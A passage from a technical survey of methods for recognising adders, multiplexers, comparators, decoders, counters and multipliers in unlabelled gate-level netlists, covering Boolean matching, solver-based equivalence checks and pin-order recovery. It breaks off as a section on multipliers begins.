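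Finding canonical forms by brute force is slow. Six million six-input cuts would require more than 500 billion transformations under NPN equivalence, or about 4 billion under reordering alone. Programs therefore rule out most candidates by comparing signatures, which are properties that are quick to compute. Equivalent functions always have the same signature, so functions with different signatures cannot match.

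The simplest signature under reordering is the number of 1s in the truth table. It fails to separate the three functions that matter most here, since MAJ3, XOR3 and the multiplexer all have four. Mohnke and Malik suggested also counting the 1s that remain when each input in turn is fixed at 1:

| Function | 1s in the table | 1s left with each input fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MAJ3 | 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
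| XOR3 | 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2:1 multiplexer | 4 | 2, 3, 3 |

These counts distinguish all three. They also show which multiplexer input is the select, because it is the only one with a count of 2. If the definition of a match allows inverted inputs, the program must also count the 1s with each input fixed at 0, because inverting an input swaps the two counts.

Another signature depends on how each input affects the output. Raising an input of a majority function from 0 to 1 can never lower the output, while raising the select input of a multiplexer can raise or lower it, depending on the data. A match has to pair inputs of the same kind, which can greatly reduce the number of input orders to try. Benini and De Micheli give the example of a seven-input selector with four inputs of the first kind and three of the second. A program has to try at most 4! × 3! = 144 orders instead of 5,040.

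A program can also compare a function's output with each of its inputs and count the truth-table rows where they agree. MAJ3 agrees with each input in six of eight rows, and XOR3 in four. Doing the same with the XOR of every subset of inputs gives the function's Hadamard spectrum. The complete spectrum identifies a function uniquely, but it has as many entries as the truth table, so programs tend to use parts of it as a filter.

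Unlike canonical forms, signatures can be the same for functions that don't match, so the program still has to test the remaining candidates. There are usually far fewer of these.

### Rows that never occur

A truth table covers every combination of values on the wires of a cut, including combinations that the rest of the circuit never produces. Engineers call the rows for these combinations don't-cares. A cell may give any output in those rows, so mapping programs can use them to match more cells to the cut.

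The NAND full adder contains an example. The wire n1 is 0 only when a and b are both 1, and n4 is 1 only when they differ, so n1 = 0 never occurs together with n4 = 1. On the cut {c, n1, n4}, the carry is ¬n1 ∨ c·n4. With the impossible rows left out, this is the same function as a multiplexer that selects c when n4 is 1 and ¬n1 when n4 is 0. The multiplexer describes a carry correctly, because the incoming carry passes through when a and b differ, and the carry equals their shared value when they are the same. Narayanan and colleagues describe the carry gates in Xilinx chips as multiplexers that work this way.

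A matcher that allowed for don't-cares would therefore report a multiplexer in every adder built like this one, and a later step would have to choose between the two descriptions. A matcher that compares complete truth tables can instead miss a majority function. If the surrounding circuit guarantees that a and b are never both 1, synthesis can reduce the carry from ab ∨ bc ∨ ca to c(a ∨ b), whose truth table is A8. This has only three 1s, so it cannot be a majority under any reordering or inversion. To recognise it, a program would have to work out which rows never occur, and that could depend on logic far upstream.

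### Exact and inverted full adders

A full adder has two outputs, so matching the truth table of only one is weak evidence of an adder. The hash function SHA-256, for example, computes the bitwise majority of three words in a step separate from its additions. Chen and colleagues' program therefore collects all the XOR3 and MAJ3 candidates and pairs those that share the same three input wires. It then checks that a single set of inversions turns both outputs into the sum and carry of a textbook adder. In the NAND example, {a, b, c} is a cut of both outputs, and no inversions are needed.

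Yin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *BoolE*, distinguish two kinds of match. In an exact full adder, the two outputs equal the sum and carry of the input wires, without inverting any signals. In an NPN full adder, each output need only belong to the same NPN class as the corresponding sum or carry function. Every exact full adder is also an NPN full adder, but not the other way round.

The difference affects the arithmetic. A one-bit subtractor computes a − b − c. Its difference output is a ⊕ b ⊕ c, the same as the sum of an adder, and its borrow output is the majority of ¬a, b and c. The truth table of the borrow is 8E, which is in the majority's class, so NPN matching treats an adder and a subtractor as the same component. But they satisfy different equations:

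adder: 2·carry + sum = a + b + c

subtractor: 2·borrow − difference = b + c − a

An analyst looking for arithmetic may be happy to find a circuit that satisfies either equation, but a proof that uses the first equation for a circuit that satisfies the second is wrong. RevSCA-2.0, a program that verifies multipliers by converting their gates into polynomials, simplifies the polynomials around each adder it recognises. According to Yin and colleagues, this step requires exact adders. Chen and colleagues ran RevSCA-2.0 on 256 correct multipliers, and it reported nine of them as faulty. They attribute this to errors in its recognition of arithmetic blocks.

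Insisting on exact matches has a high cost in coverage. In a 128-bit multiplier mapped to a factory's cells, Yin and colleagues' program identified 14,713 NPN full adders, of which only 3,418 were exact. (Their program also rewrites the netlist to recover adders lost to optimisation.)

Loose matching can also find too many matches. A half adder is an XOR and an AND of the same two wires. The nine-gate circuit contains no exact half adder, because no wire carries ab or the AND of c and n4. Under NPN equivalence it contains six, which is a poor description of one full adder. The gate n4 is the XOR of a and b, and n1, n2 and n3 each compute an AND of a and b up to inversion, so any of the three could be the carry. Similarly, the sum output is the XOR of c and n4, and n5, n6 and n7 could each be its carry.

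Yin and colleagues argue that NPN matches are inadequate for verification because they do not guarantee logical equivalence. This is true if the program reports only the class, but a program that also records which wires it inverted has an exact description of the circuit and could use the subtractor's equation where that is correct. The obstacle may instead be that existing verification programs are designed for the plain form.

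How strict the matching should be depends partly on the netlist's format. In an ordinary netlist, an inverter's output has its own wire. If an adder takes the inverse of a from an inverter, the program can draw the cut after the inverter and find an exact majority function. Many synthesis and verification tools instead convert the circuit to an and-inverter graph, which contains only two-input ANDs and marks inversions on the connections. The inverse of a then has no wire of its own to serve as an input to the cut, so matching has to allow for inversions some other way.

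The harm a wrong match can do depends partly on how the matches are used. Chen and colleagues use theirs as hints for a neural network that guesses a multiplier's design. A solver then compares the multiplier with a verified one of the guessed design. A bad hint can lead to a worse guess and a slower comparison, but it can't make the solver accept a faulty circuit. With features based on the matched blocks, the network's first guess at the type of the final adder was right 85% of the time, against 76% with simpler features.

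Subramanyan and colleagues allow reordering but not inversions when they match bitslices. This keeps the matches precise, but each inverted form needs its own library entry. If a function matches no entry but recurs on many gates with a shared input, the program can still group those gates into an unknown module. They suggest having a human analyst inspect these modules, or running a second round of matching that allows inversions.

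## Assembling slices into adders, multiplexers, comparators and counters

Cut matching produces a list of one-bit functions, each with an output wire and a few input wires. A 32-bit adder appears in this list as about 64 sums and carries, scattered among thousands of unrelated matches. To find the whole adder, a program has to look at how the matching slices connect.

### Multiplexers

All the slices of a word-wide 2:1 multiplexer share a select wire, so Subramanyan and colleagues collect every slice that computes sa ∨ ¬sb and group them by s. Their program uses a simple wiring check to treat duplicated select wires as one. In a floating-point unit of about 14,000 gates, grouping slices by shared signals gave 140 multiplexers and 59 decoders.

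Grouping the slices sorts their data wires into two words. The wires that the slices pass on when s is 1 form one word, and those they pass on when s is 0 form the other. But the order of the bits within each word remains unknown, because the slices are identical and do not connect to one another.

Slices that share a select wire may not belong together, since one control signal can switch two unrelated words. Klix and colleagues split such groups based on the neighbouring components. For example, if a 32-bit multiplexer feeds two 16-bit registers, their program splits it into two 16-bit multiplexers. One split can lead to another further along, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. In the iPhone chip it ended with 160 multiplexers, though the team had no reference list to check them against.

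Very wide multiplexers, such as an 8:1 multiplexer, have too many inputs for a six-wire cut, so they first appear as several smaller ones. Subramanyan and colleagues fuse two multiplexers if all the outputs of one are inputs of the other. For example, two 4:1 multiplexers that feed a 2:1 multiplexer become a single 8:1 multiplexer. The program also fuses a decoder with the multiplexers whose select wires it drives.

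### Adders and the order of their operands

Subramanyan and colleagues find ripple-carry adders by searching for chains in which the output of each slice is an input of the next. They found 37 adders or subtractors in the floating-point unit. Using the same search with XOR slices, they found ten parity trees in the unit. A parity tree computes whether a word contains an odd number of 1s.

Suppose the matcher has found four pairs of XOR3 and MAJ3 functions in a netlist with arbitrary wire numbers:

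| Slice | Input wires | XOR3 output | MAJ3 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | w1, w10, w15 | w17 | w12 |
| Q | w2, w6, w9 | w18 | w13 |
| R | w3, w8, w12 | w19 | w16 |
| S | w4, w7, w13 | w20 | w15 |

Three carry outputs feed other slices. Wire w13 runs from Q to S, w15 from S to P, and w12 from P to R, so the slices from the lowest bit up are Q, S, P, R. The sum bits, in the same order, are on w18, w20, w17 and w19, and the final carry is on w16.

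The operands are harder to separate. Apart from the incoming carries, the inputs are w4 and w7 for S, w1 and w10 for P, and w3 and w8 for R, and each pair contains one bit of each operand. Q has three inputs not yet accounted for, one of which must be the carry into the whole adder. The outputs of XOR3 and MAJ3 don't depend on the order of their inputs, so we can't tell from the slices which wire is which. There are three choices for the carry input and eight ways to divide the other wires into two numbers, which makes 24 readings. The circuit adds correctly under all of them. For instance, swapping the lowest bits of 5 and 2 gives 4 and 3, which have the same total.

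The surrounding circuit can show which of the adder's inputs belong to each operand. Narayanan and colleagues suggest grouping the flip-flops that feed the adder. If w9, w4, w1 and w3 come from flip-flops with one enable signal, and w2, w7, w10 and w8 come from flip-flops with another, then each group is one operand, listed from lowest bit to highest, and w6 is the carry input.

A subtractor is easier to interpret than an adder because you can tell from each slice which input wire belongs to the number being subtracted from. In a slice computing a − b, the outgoing borrow is the majority of ¬a, b and the incoming borrow, so raising a can only lower the outgoing borrow, while raising b can only raise it.

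In an adder without a carry input, the lowest bit is a half adder. Its carry is an AND, so a search for majority functions misses it and finds a chain that starts one bit too high. The program has to check whether the wire entering the chain is the AND of two more operand bits. Otherwise it will report a four-bit adder as a three-bit adder with a carry input.

Faster adders may have no chain to follow. According to Karadağ and colleagues, a common way to order their wires is to count how many outputs each input affects. In a four-bit adder with a final carry, the inputs at the lowest position affect all five outputs, and those at the next three positions affect four, three and two. The counts are the same however the adder computes its carries, because every correct adder produces the same sums.

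Once a program has found the order of an adder's bits, it can pass that order on to nearby registers and multiplexers, which have no inherent order. Klix and colleagues do this along the datapath, starting from adders and memories. If two neighbours give the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the program treats them as agreeing, since one is a shifted copy of the other. It settles real conflicts by majority vote. On six test designs, the program ordered an average of 86% of the groups of wires, and 97% of the orders that could be checked were correct.

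### Comparators

A program can find an equality comparator by starting from a wide AND, or a tree of smaller ones, and checking whether each input is the XNOR (an XOR with its output inverted) of two wires. Synthesis may instead use XOR slices and a NOR, which compute the same overall function. A six-wire cut covers three pairs of bits at once. An earlier version of the program by Subramanyan and colleagues found 31 equality comparators in the floating-point unit and six in an 8051 microcontroller.

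This component shows an analyst which operand bits the circuit compares with each other, but not the order of the pairs or which bit of a pair belongs to which operand.

If one of the words is a constant, the XNOR slices disappear, since ¬(x ⊕ 1) is x and ¬(x ⊕ 0) is ¬x. A test for whether a four-bit number equals 9 (1001 in binary) shrinks to x₃¬x₂¬x₁x₀, which has the same form as one output of a decoder.

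A magnitude comparator can be a subtractor that keeps only its last borrow, which is 1 exactly when the number being subtracted is larger. A program can distinguish this borrow chain from a complete subtractor because the chain has no XOR3 outputs.

In practice, this search often has nothing to follow. Subramanyan and colleagues could match the slices of less-than and greater-than circuits, but the connections between the slices formed no clean pattern, so the team left these circuits to a human analyst. A likely reason is that only one output matters, which gives synthesis more freedom. It can compare the upper and lower halves of the words separately and then combine the results:

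greater = g₁ ∨ e₁g₀

Here g₁ means that the upper half of the first word is greater than the upper half of the second, e₁ means that the upper halves are equal, and g₀ means that the lower half of the first word is greater than the lower half of the second. Synthesis can split the halves again in the same way, and the resulting tree can have many shapes.

### Decoders

A decoder's outputs do not feed one another, and in a large decoder each output depends on more than six wires. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore use a separate search that traces each possible output gate back to the flip-flops and chip inputs that can affect it, then groups the gates that depend on exactly the same set. The sum bits of an adder do not form such a group, because higher bits depend on more inputs than lower ones.

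The traced region usually includes extra gates, such as those that compute the number to be decoded. The program removes the gates upstream of every output in the group. The remaining gates form the candidate decoder, and the wires that enter it are its inputs.

For a decoder with 16 outputs, the program then needs 16 checks to prove that each output can be 1 and 120 to prove that no two can be 1 together. It uses binary decision diagrams, a way of writing logic functions in which equal functions always have the same form, which makes it immediately clear whether the AND of two outputs is always 0. The same test with 0 and 1 swapped covers decoders that mark the chosen output with a 0.

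Some circuits that pass are not decoders. For example, a comparator with separate outputs for "less", "equal" and "greater" meets every condition, because all three outputs depend on the same bits and exactly one is 1 at any time. The label "decoder" therefore describes only how the outputs behave, which may not match what the designer intended.

The label can still be useful. Subramanyan and colleagues hid a Trojan in the controller of a voting machine. After someone pressed a secret sequence of seven keys, all later votes went to one candidate. Their program reported several more decoders and demultiplexers than in the clean design, and these belonged to the logic that recognised the sequence. It also reported two more multiplexers and one more register, which replaced the voter's choice with the stored one. The design had few multiplexers and registers, so an analyst would probably have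 noticed the extra ones even without the clean version.

### Counters

The 8051 design has 2,748 latches, so about 20 billion ordered sets of three could be a three-bit counter, and larger counters add more candidates. Subramanyan and colleagues narrow the search with a graph in which each latch or flip-flop is a node, and an arrow runs from p to q if a path of gates leads from p's output to q's input.

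Bit i of a counter flips when all the lower bits are 1, so it receives an arrow from itself and from every lower bit, but none from a higher bit. Take three flip-flops named u, v and w, with these arrows:

| From | To u | To v | To w |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | yes | no | no |
| v | yes | yes | yes |
| w | yes | no | yes |

Putting them in the order v, w, u turns the table into a triangle:

| From | To v | To w | To u |
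|---|---|---|---|
| v | yes | yes | yes |
| w | no | yes | yes |
| u | no | no | yes |

If these flip-flops form a counter, v must be the lowest bit and u the highest. But the arrows show only that signals can travel between the flip-flops, so the program still has to prove that the circuit counts.

The program does not need to identify the logic behind the reset r, the enable e and the set signal s. It fixes the counter's own bits and looks at what remains of the logic that computes the next value of bit i:

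| Lower bits | Bit i now | Next value of bit i in a counter |
|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 0 | s ∨ ¬r·e |
| all 1 | 1 | s ∨ ¬r·¬e |
| at least one 0 | 1 | s ∨ ¬r |
| at least one 0 | 0 | s |

The expressions on the right do not depend on i, so every bit of a real counter must give the same result in each case. A SAT solver checks this by searching for values of the control wires that make two bits disagree. If it proves that no such values exist, the bits agree.

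Suppose the logic in front of the three flip-flops computes the following, where x, y and z are wires from elsewhere in the chip:

next v = ¬z(v ⊕ xy)

next w = ¬z(w ⊕ xyv)

next u = ¬z(u ⊕ xyvw)

Fixing the counter bits gives:

| Bit | Lower bits all 1, bit is 0 | Lower bits all 1, bit is 1 | A lower bit is 0, bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | ¬z·xy | ¬z·¬(xy) | does not arise |
| w | ¬z·xy | ¬z·¬(xy) | ¬z |
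| u | ¬z·xy | ¬z·¬(xy) | ¬z |

Each column agrees, and in the remaining case the next value is always 0. The circuit is a three-bit counter that resets when z is 1 and counts when x and y are both 1. If the logic for u contained x in place of xy, the solver would find the values x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0. With v and w both 1, the top bit would flip while the lower two stayed the same, so the program would reject the set.

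The published description of the test covers only the three cases in this last table, which is not quite enough. For example, a two-bit circuit in which the next value of q₀ is ¬q₀ and the next value of q₁ is ¬(q₀q₁) has the triangular pattern and passes all three comparisons, but it alternates between 00 and 11. Checking the missing case would expose the error, because a counter at 00 should leave q₁ at 0.

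This one entry covers a large family of functions. If r, e and s depend on just three wires, 65,536 functions for the next value of a bit fit the rule, although some of them never make the circuit count. No stored list of truth tables could cover every control circuit a designer might attach.

The family still does not cover every counter. The three-bit counter inside the add-shift multiplier from ISCAS-89 stops at 5, so its lowest bit must flip at 1 but not at 5. The lowest bit therefore depends on the highest, and this extra arrow breaks the triangle. A counter that can run in both directions also fails. Its lowest bit flips at every step, but the next bit flips at a 1 below it only when the circuit is counting up, so the two bits do not have the same enable condition. The program's mirrored test for counters that run down fails for the same reason.

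Subramanyan and colleagues found five counters in the 8051 design. In another design, a network router, two of the counters were pointers to the head and tail of a queue, which helped the team understand the surrounding logic. A similar search finds shift registers, where each flip-flop feeds only the next one, and it found seven in the floating-point unit. The search for counters took more computation than any other part of the program.

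Narayanan and colleagues reduce this work by first grouping flip-flops with the same control signals and looking for counters only within each group. Across their test designs, 48 of the 52 counters that their program reported were correct. But the shortcut depends on the control signals differing enough. In an encryption circuit where every flip-flop had the same control signals, the program identified no registers, counters or shift registers.

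Newer work replaces the hand-written entry with a language model. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) also groups related flip-flops by their wiring, then gives a model all the logic that computes one group's next values and asks for a short description in ordinary design code. A formal checker either proves that the description is equivalent to the original logic or returns a counterexample, and the model can try again. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a low-cost model, the method recovered a 12-bit up/down counter in all ten runs, at a median cost of four cents. The same model failed in all 13 attempts with the standard prompt when it was given the whole 110-gate netlist at once. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines a model with recognition tools and proofs for circuits without flip-flops, and recovered all 30 designs in a contest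 set.

Such a model doesn't need a library entry for each kind of counter, and the proof rules out answers that are plausible but wrong. But recovery still depends on how the netlist is divided. Efe and colleagues tried five ways, and only the one that kept the complete logic of related flip-flops together led to recovery.

### Carry chains on reprogrammable chips

The dedicated carry gates on FPGAs make much of the search for adders unnecessary. A carry block in the Xilinx chips that Narayanan and colleagues studied handles four bits, each with two inputs, S and DI. For each bit, a multiplexer passes on the incoming carry when S is 1 and DI when S is 0, and an XOR gate combines S with the incoming carry to produce the sum.

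For addition, the surrounding lookup tables set S to a ⊕ b and DI to either a or b. For subtraction, the circuit inverts one operand and starts the chain with a carry of 1.

The program looks for a carry block whose carry input is the constant 0, then follows the last carry output from block to block until the chain ends. Because the pins have fixed numbers, the chain also gives the order of the bits. Magnitude comparators are easy to spot in these chains because they output a single bit, where an adder outputs a word. If a chain can both add and subtract, a control wire reaches every S input. The program sets that wire to 0 and then to 1, and looks up the resulting function each time.

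A counter on an FPGA is often a chain that adds a constant to the number held in a set of flip-flops and stores the sum back in them. To check for this, Klix and colleagues compare a chain with A + n and A − n, where n is a constant, as well as with A + B and A − B.

Finding a chain is easier than identifying the operation it performs. Narayanan and colleagues identified all 15 chains in a signal-processing circuit and 87 of 119 in an image-processing circuit, but only 2 of 17 in a floating-point unit. On average, the modules they built around chains contained 54% of a design's elements, while the operations they could identify covered 29%. Chains often failed to match because the surrounding logic differed from the form stored in the library.

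Klix and colleagues make fewer assumptions about that logic. Their program tries several boundaries around each chain, works out possible operand orders from how many outputs each input affects, and gives every version to a solver. Across six designs, each synthesised for both Xilinx and Lattice chips, it verified the function of 94% of the chains under at least one control setting. It failed on the rest mostly because they were too entangled with neighbouring logic for it to find a suitable boundary. The team released its tools for HAL, an open-source netlist analysis program that Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) describe in *HAL* as widely used in academic research.

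Ordinary chips have no dedicated carry gates to start from. Karadağ and colleagues note that some methods instead rebuild half adders from patterns of XOR gates, which works only if synthesis has preserved those patterns.

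## Matching whole modules when pin order and control settings are unknown

Some components cannot be assembled from slices because they perform several operations, have slices with more than six inputs, or have no regular pattern of connections. An analyst can instead cut out the whole module and compare it with a complete reference circuit. To do this, the analyst must find the module's boundary, the control values that select each operation, and which wire corresponds to which pin of the reference.

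### Cutting out the logic between words

Datapath modules mostly take words as inputs and produce words as outputs, so Subramanyan and colleagues look for modules in the logic between words. They get the first words from slices they have already assembled, such as the data words of a multiplexer. To find more words, their program follows each known word through the gates around it. It marks every bit of the word D, which stands for a bit that can be 0 or 1, and marks wires whose values are unknown X. It then computes each gate's output from these symbols. For example, D AND 1 is D, and 0 AND X is 0.

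Suppose each bit D of a word enters a NAND gate together with the same control wire c. When c is 1, each gate outputs ¬D, so the outputs form another word, an inverted copy of the first. The program doesn't know in advance which control wires matter, so it takes nearby wires three at a time and tries all eight settings.

Once the program has two input words and an output word, it cuts out the largest piece of combinational logic between them. Any other wires that enter this piece are its side inputs, and the program leaves their values open for now. The weak point is the search for words, because the program never cuts out a module if it misses the module's output word.

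### Listing every possible module

Without any known words, a program could list every group of gates that might be a module. White's all-or-none rule for gate inputs leaves 522 such groups in the 22-gate three-bit adder. The numbers for somewhat larger test circuits are much worse:

| Gates in the circuit | Groups of any size | Groups of at most 20 gates | Groups of at most 10 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
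| 40 | 185,196 | not reported | 823 |
| 48 | did not finish | 30,584,750 | 7,450 |
| 54 | 104,178,928 | not reported | 3,826 |
| 79 | did not finish | 12,261,533 | 4,722 |
| 89 | did not finish | not reported | 55,354 |

Listing the groups in the 54-gate circuit took 71 minutes, and a program would still have to test what each group computes. White reduced the number of tests by testing only one group from each set with identical wiring. This helped in a 33-gate circuit, where 726,032 groups had about 124,000 different wirings, but in one 24-gate circuit all 12,171 groups were wired differently. White concluded that this kind of search should be limited to circuits with fewer than about 100 gates.

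Limiting the size of the groups makes the search feasible but excludes most of the modules an analyst wants. A limit of 20 gates rules out even the three-bit adder. White proposed working upwards, replacing each recognised module with a single node so that larger modules contain only a few nodes.

Chang (2020), in *Digital Circuit Reverse Engineering Using Macro block mapping Methods*, built a program that works in this way. It starts from single outputs:

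1. List the 6-feasible cuts of a gate and compare their functions with the outputs of the library components.
2. If one matches an output of a component with several outputs, search the later gates for the others.
3. Check the boundary. Every output must drive something outside the group, and every other gate in the group must drive only gates inside it.
4. Keep the largest component found at that gate, replace it with a single node and continue.

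The results on ISCAS circuits varied widely. The program assigned 59.8% of a 657-cell circuit to known components in 11 seconds, but only 0.6% of a 508-cell circuit in about two minutes. It spent eight minutes on c3540, the arithmetic unit that Hansen and colleagues had worked out by hand, and covered 6.4% of it. It had produced nothing after 20 minutes on a 1,132-cell circuit.

Chang explains that the method depends on recognising components as it goes, because each one makes the circuit smaller and leaves fewer cuts to test later. When the program recognises few components, a single gate can have more than 500 cuts, and the program may have to run a slow Boolean matching test on many of them. The components it found were mostly small and scattered. Cutting between words is therefore the more promising approach for large modules, as long as the analyst can find the words.

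### Testing a module that performs several operations

To compare a candidate with a reference circuit, a program feeds the same data to both and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to an XOR gate. An OR gate then combines the XOR outputs, so the result is 1 exactly when at least one pair differs. Engineers call this arrangement a miter.

Let X be the values of the data inputs, Y the values of the side inputs, and M(X, Y) the output of the miter. If the candidate has no side inputs, a SAT solver can search for data that make M equal to 1, and the circuits are equivalent if there are none. With side inputs, the condition for a match is

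∃Y ∀X: M(X, Y) = 0

In words, some setting of the side inputs makes the two circuits agree on all data. The order of ∃ and ∀ matters. For example, a useless module could just copy its side input y to its output. For any data, one of the two values of y agrees with a one-bit reference, so the module would pass if y could change with the data. But no fixed value of y works for all data unless the reference always outputs the same bit.

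As an example, take a unit that receives two 2-bit numbers, a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, and a control wire t:

s₀ = a₀ ⊕ b₀

s₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ b₀(a₀ ⊕ t)

The last term is the carry a₀b₀ when t is 0 and the borrow ¬a₀b₀ when t is 1. The reference is a 2-bit adder that drops its final carry:

r₀ = a₀ ⊕ b₀

r₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ a₀b₀

The lower outputs always agree, so M is the XOR of the upper ones:

M = b₀(a₀ ⊕ t) ⊕ a₀b₀ = t·b₀

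When t is 0, M is 0 for all data, so the unit adds. With a subtractor as the reference, M = ¬t·b₀, which is 0 for all data when t is 1, so the unit then subtracts. Both miters depend on b₀ because adding 0 or 2 to a 2-bit number gives the same 2-bit result as subtracting 0 or 2, so the two operations differ only when b is odd.

Real modules are too complicated to simplify by hand like this. One common procedure, which Gascón and colleagues use, has two solvers take turns:

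1. The first solver proposes a setting of the side inputs. If none is left, the circuits do not match.
2. The second solver searches for data on which the circuits disagree under that setting. If there are none, the setting is a match.
3. Otherwise, the first solver adds the requirement that the circuits agree on those data, and the procedure repeats.

In the example, the first solver might propose t = 1. The second could respond with a = 0 and b = 1, for which the unit outputs 3 (−1 in 2-bit arithmetic) and the adder outputs 1. The circuits agree for these values of a and b only if t = 0, and the second solver finds no counterexample to that setting. With 20 side inputs there are about a million settings, but a single counterexample can eliminate many of them.

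Subramanyan and colleagues used the exists-forall test to find the 8-bit arithmetic unit in the 8051 design. They compared candidates with a fixed set of reference modules for common operations, such as addition, subtraction and rotation. They did not need to know the control codes, since the solver finds them. But the test would miss an operation that none of the reference modules performs.

A match proves only that the module can perform an operation under some setting. The rest of the chip may never produce that setting, so the analyst still has to check the logic that drives the side inputs.

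### How many pin orders there are

A miter connects each wire of the candidate to a particular pin of the reference, so the analyst must know which wire carries which bit. Trying every order is infeasible for wide components. The 64 inputs of a 32-bit adder can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 10⁸⁹. If the analyst knows which wires belong to which operand, about 7 × 10⁷⁰ orders remain. The order of the 32 sum bits may also be unknown, which multiplies either number by 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

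A few well-chosen inputs can eliminate nearly all of these orders. Take a 2-bit adder with input wires p, q, r and s and output wires x, y and z, all in unknown order. Set one or two inputs to 1, leave the others at 0, and note which output becomes 1:

| Inputs set to 1 | Output that becomes 1 |
|---|---|
| p | y |
| r | y |
| q | x |
| s | x |
| p and r | x |
| q and s | z |

Wires p and r have the same effect, so they carry bits of equal weight. The same is true of q and s. Setting two bits of equal weight to 1 produces a 1 in the next position up, so p and r are the lower bits, q and s are the upper bits, and the outputs from lowest to highest are y, x and z. Six tests have reduced 144 possible orders to four. These differ only in which bit of each pair belongs to which operand, and an adder's outputs are the same for all four.

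### Patterns in recorded behaviour

This reasoning is specific to adders, and every other component in a library would need its own argument. More general methods compare the behaviour of the unknown block with that of a library component. Li, Wasson and Seshia (2012), in *Reverse engineering circuits using behavioral pattern mining*, record the inputs and outputs of both circuits as they run and search the recordings for patterns. For example, one wire might always become 1 just after another does. If two pins of the library component show the same pattern, they are good candidates to match the two wires.

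The team demonstrated the method on publicly available circuits. It assumes that the analyst has already separated the block from the rest of the netlist, as Subramanyan and colleagues point out. Recordings cover only the inputs someone tried, so any correspondence inferred from them still needs a formal proof.

### Putting the pin order into the formula

Gascón and colleagues leave the pin order for the solver to find, along with the control settings:

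∃ pin orders, control settings ∀ data: the block agrees with the template

These templates require more prior knowledge than the other two methods, since the user has to supply the control wires, the unordered words and the expected operations. One template, for example, describes a block that adds two words under one unknown control setting and compares them under another. The same pin orders have to work for both operations, so each operation can help determine the order for the other.

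To reduce the number of possible pin orders, the team counts how many outputs each input affects. Control wires complicate the comparison because a data wire may affect some outputs only under certain settings. Fixing the controls can only remove such effects. A wire that affects three of the block's outputs therefore cannot match a template pin that affects five, but a wire that affects five could match a pin that affects three.

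The team tested 40 cases, half of them true matches, using netlists of arithmetic units, multipliers, shifters and counters. A modified version of the Yices solver solved 37 of the 40 cases within an hour each. Many cases that the solvers could not finish in an hour became solvable once the team added the counts of affected outputs.

Small details of the solver also made a large difference. The formula has a yes-or-no variable for every possible pairing of a wire with a pin. Yices normally tries "no" first, which eliminates only one pairing, whereas a "yes" excludes every other pin for that wire and every other wire for that pin, so the team changed the solver to try "yes" first. Three general-purpose solvers for this kind of formula did badly, with one solving three cases and the other two solving none. In a talk about the work, Gascón and colleagues concluded that simply combining two solvers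 is not enough.

### Comparing graphs of behaviour

*Simulation Graphs for Reverse Engineering*, by Soeken, Sterin and colleagues, turns tests like those in the adder example into a general method. They draw a graph of the block with a node for every input, test and output. An arrow runs from each input to every test that sets it to 1, and from each test to every output it makes 1. They then draw the same kind of graph for a library component and search for it inside the block's graph.

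This is the subgraph isomorphism problem again, but the graph records behaviour instead of wiring, so two adders built from different gates have the same graph. A match only shows that the candidate and the component agree on the tests in the graph, so a separate program has to prove that they are equivalent.

The set of tests must not depend on the order of the pins, so if it includes one test with two 1s, it must include every test with two 1s. For a block with 320 inputs, there are 51,361 tests with one 1, two 1s or all 1s. Including the tests with three 1s would add another 5.4 million. According to Azriel and colleagues, Doom and colleagues used a simpler version of the idea in the 1990s, setting one input to 1 at a time and comparing the resulting outputs. Doom's method required the subcircuit to contain one component and nothing else.

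Soeken and colleagues allow the block to contain other logic, and the user does not have to say which wires form the operands. But the component's inputs and outputs must be among the block's inputs and outputs. The team can relax this requirement slightly for outputs by treating gates a few levels inside the block as extra outputs.

The method was tested on ten blocks with 64 to 320 inputs, searching each for 32-bit adders, subtractors, multipliers and shifters. In the final experiments, every match it reported was correct. The basic graph search sometimes found nothing in an hour, but finished within seconds when it also used information about which inputs each output depends on. Collecting that information took up to 11 minutes per block.

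These results come from favourable conditions. A program generated each block by combining library components with some unrelated gates, so the components' pins were always on the block's boundary. Finding such blocks in a real chip is a separate problem that, according to Soeken and colleagues, nobody had yet solved satisfactorily.

If synthesis moves an inverter across a block's boundary, the tests give different results and the graphs no longer match. The team wrote a version that allows for inverted inputs and outputs, but it produced no results within an hour, even for 8-bit components.

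Ignoring pin order can also hide differences that matter. A left shifter becomes a right shifter if its data wires and outputs are numbered in reverse, so the method treats the two as the same component. An analyst has to use the order of bits in neighbouring modules to tell which way the module shifts.

### Control wires and multipliers

Soeken and colleagues' method has no built-in way to handle control wires, but a program can set them to each combination of values in turn and repeat the search. The team compared this approach with Gascón and colleagues' template method on cases known to match. For an arithmetic unit with two control wires, Soeken's approach took 6.9 seconds to find one operation and 1.4 seconds to find another, while the template method took 361 and 182 seconds. Soeken's approach was given no information about which wires belonged to which operand.

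The result was the opposite for c3540. With 34 control wires, it has about 17 billion control settings, and the search timed out after an hour. The template method took 35.5 seconds. The graph method seems better for blocks with few controls and unknown operands, while templates seem better for blocks with many controls when the analyst already has a reasonable guess about them.

Multipliers need different tests because a single 1 among the inputs leaves one operand at 0, so the product is always 0. At first, the graph method produced several wrong matches for multipliers. The team corrected this by adding tests in which every input but one is 1.

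Proving a match is harder still. For a 16-bit multiplier, the graph search found the right pin order in 0.1 seconds, but the equivalence check had not finished after an hour. For the 32-bit multipliers, the team confirmed the matches by comparing pin names, which an analyst with an unlabelled netlist could not do. The team suggests adding common multiplier designs to the library so the checker can compare circuits with similar internal structure.

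## When synthesis has broken up the adders and multipliers

Comparing two complete multipliers is so slow that most attempts to recognise one start from the adders inside it. This works well on a textbook multiplier. But synthesis often rearranges the logic and removes some of the wires between the adders, so a cut can no longer include those wires.

### The adders inside a multiplier

A multiplier has three stages. The first forms the partial products, which in the simplest design takes n² AND gates for two n-bit numbers. The second uses full and half adders to combine the bits in each column until no more than two remain, as *AC-Refiner* (2025) describes. The third is an ordinary adder that sums the last two rows.

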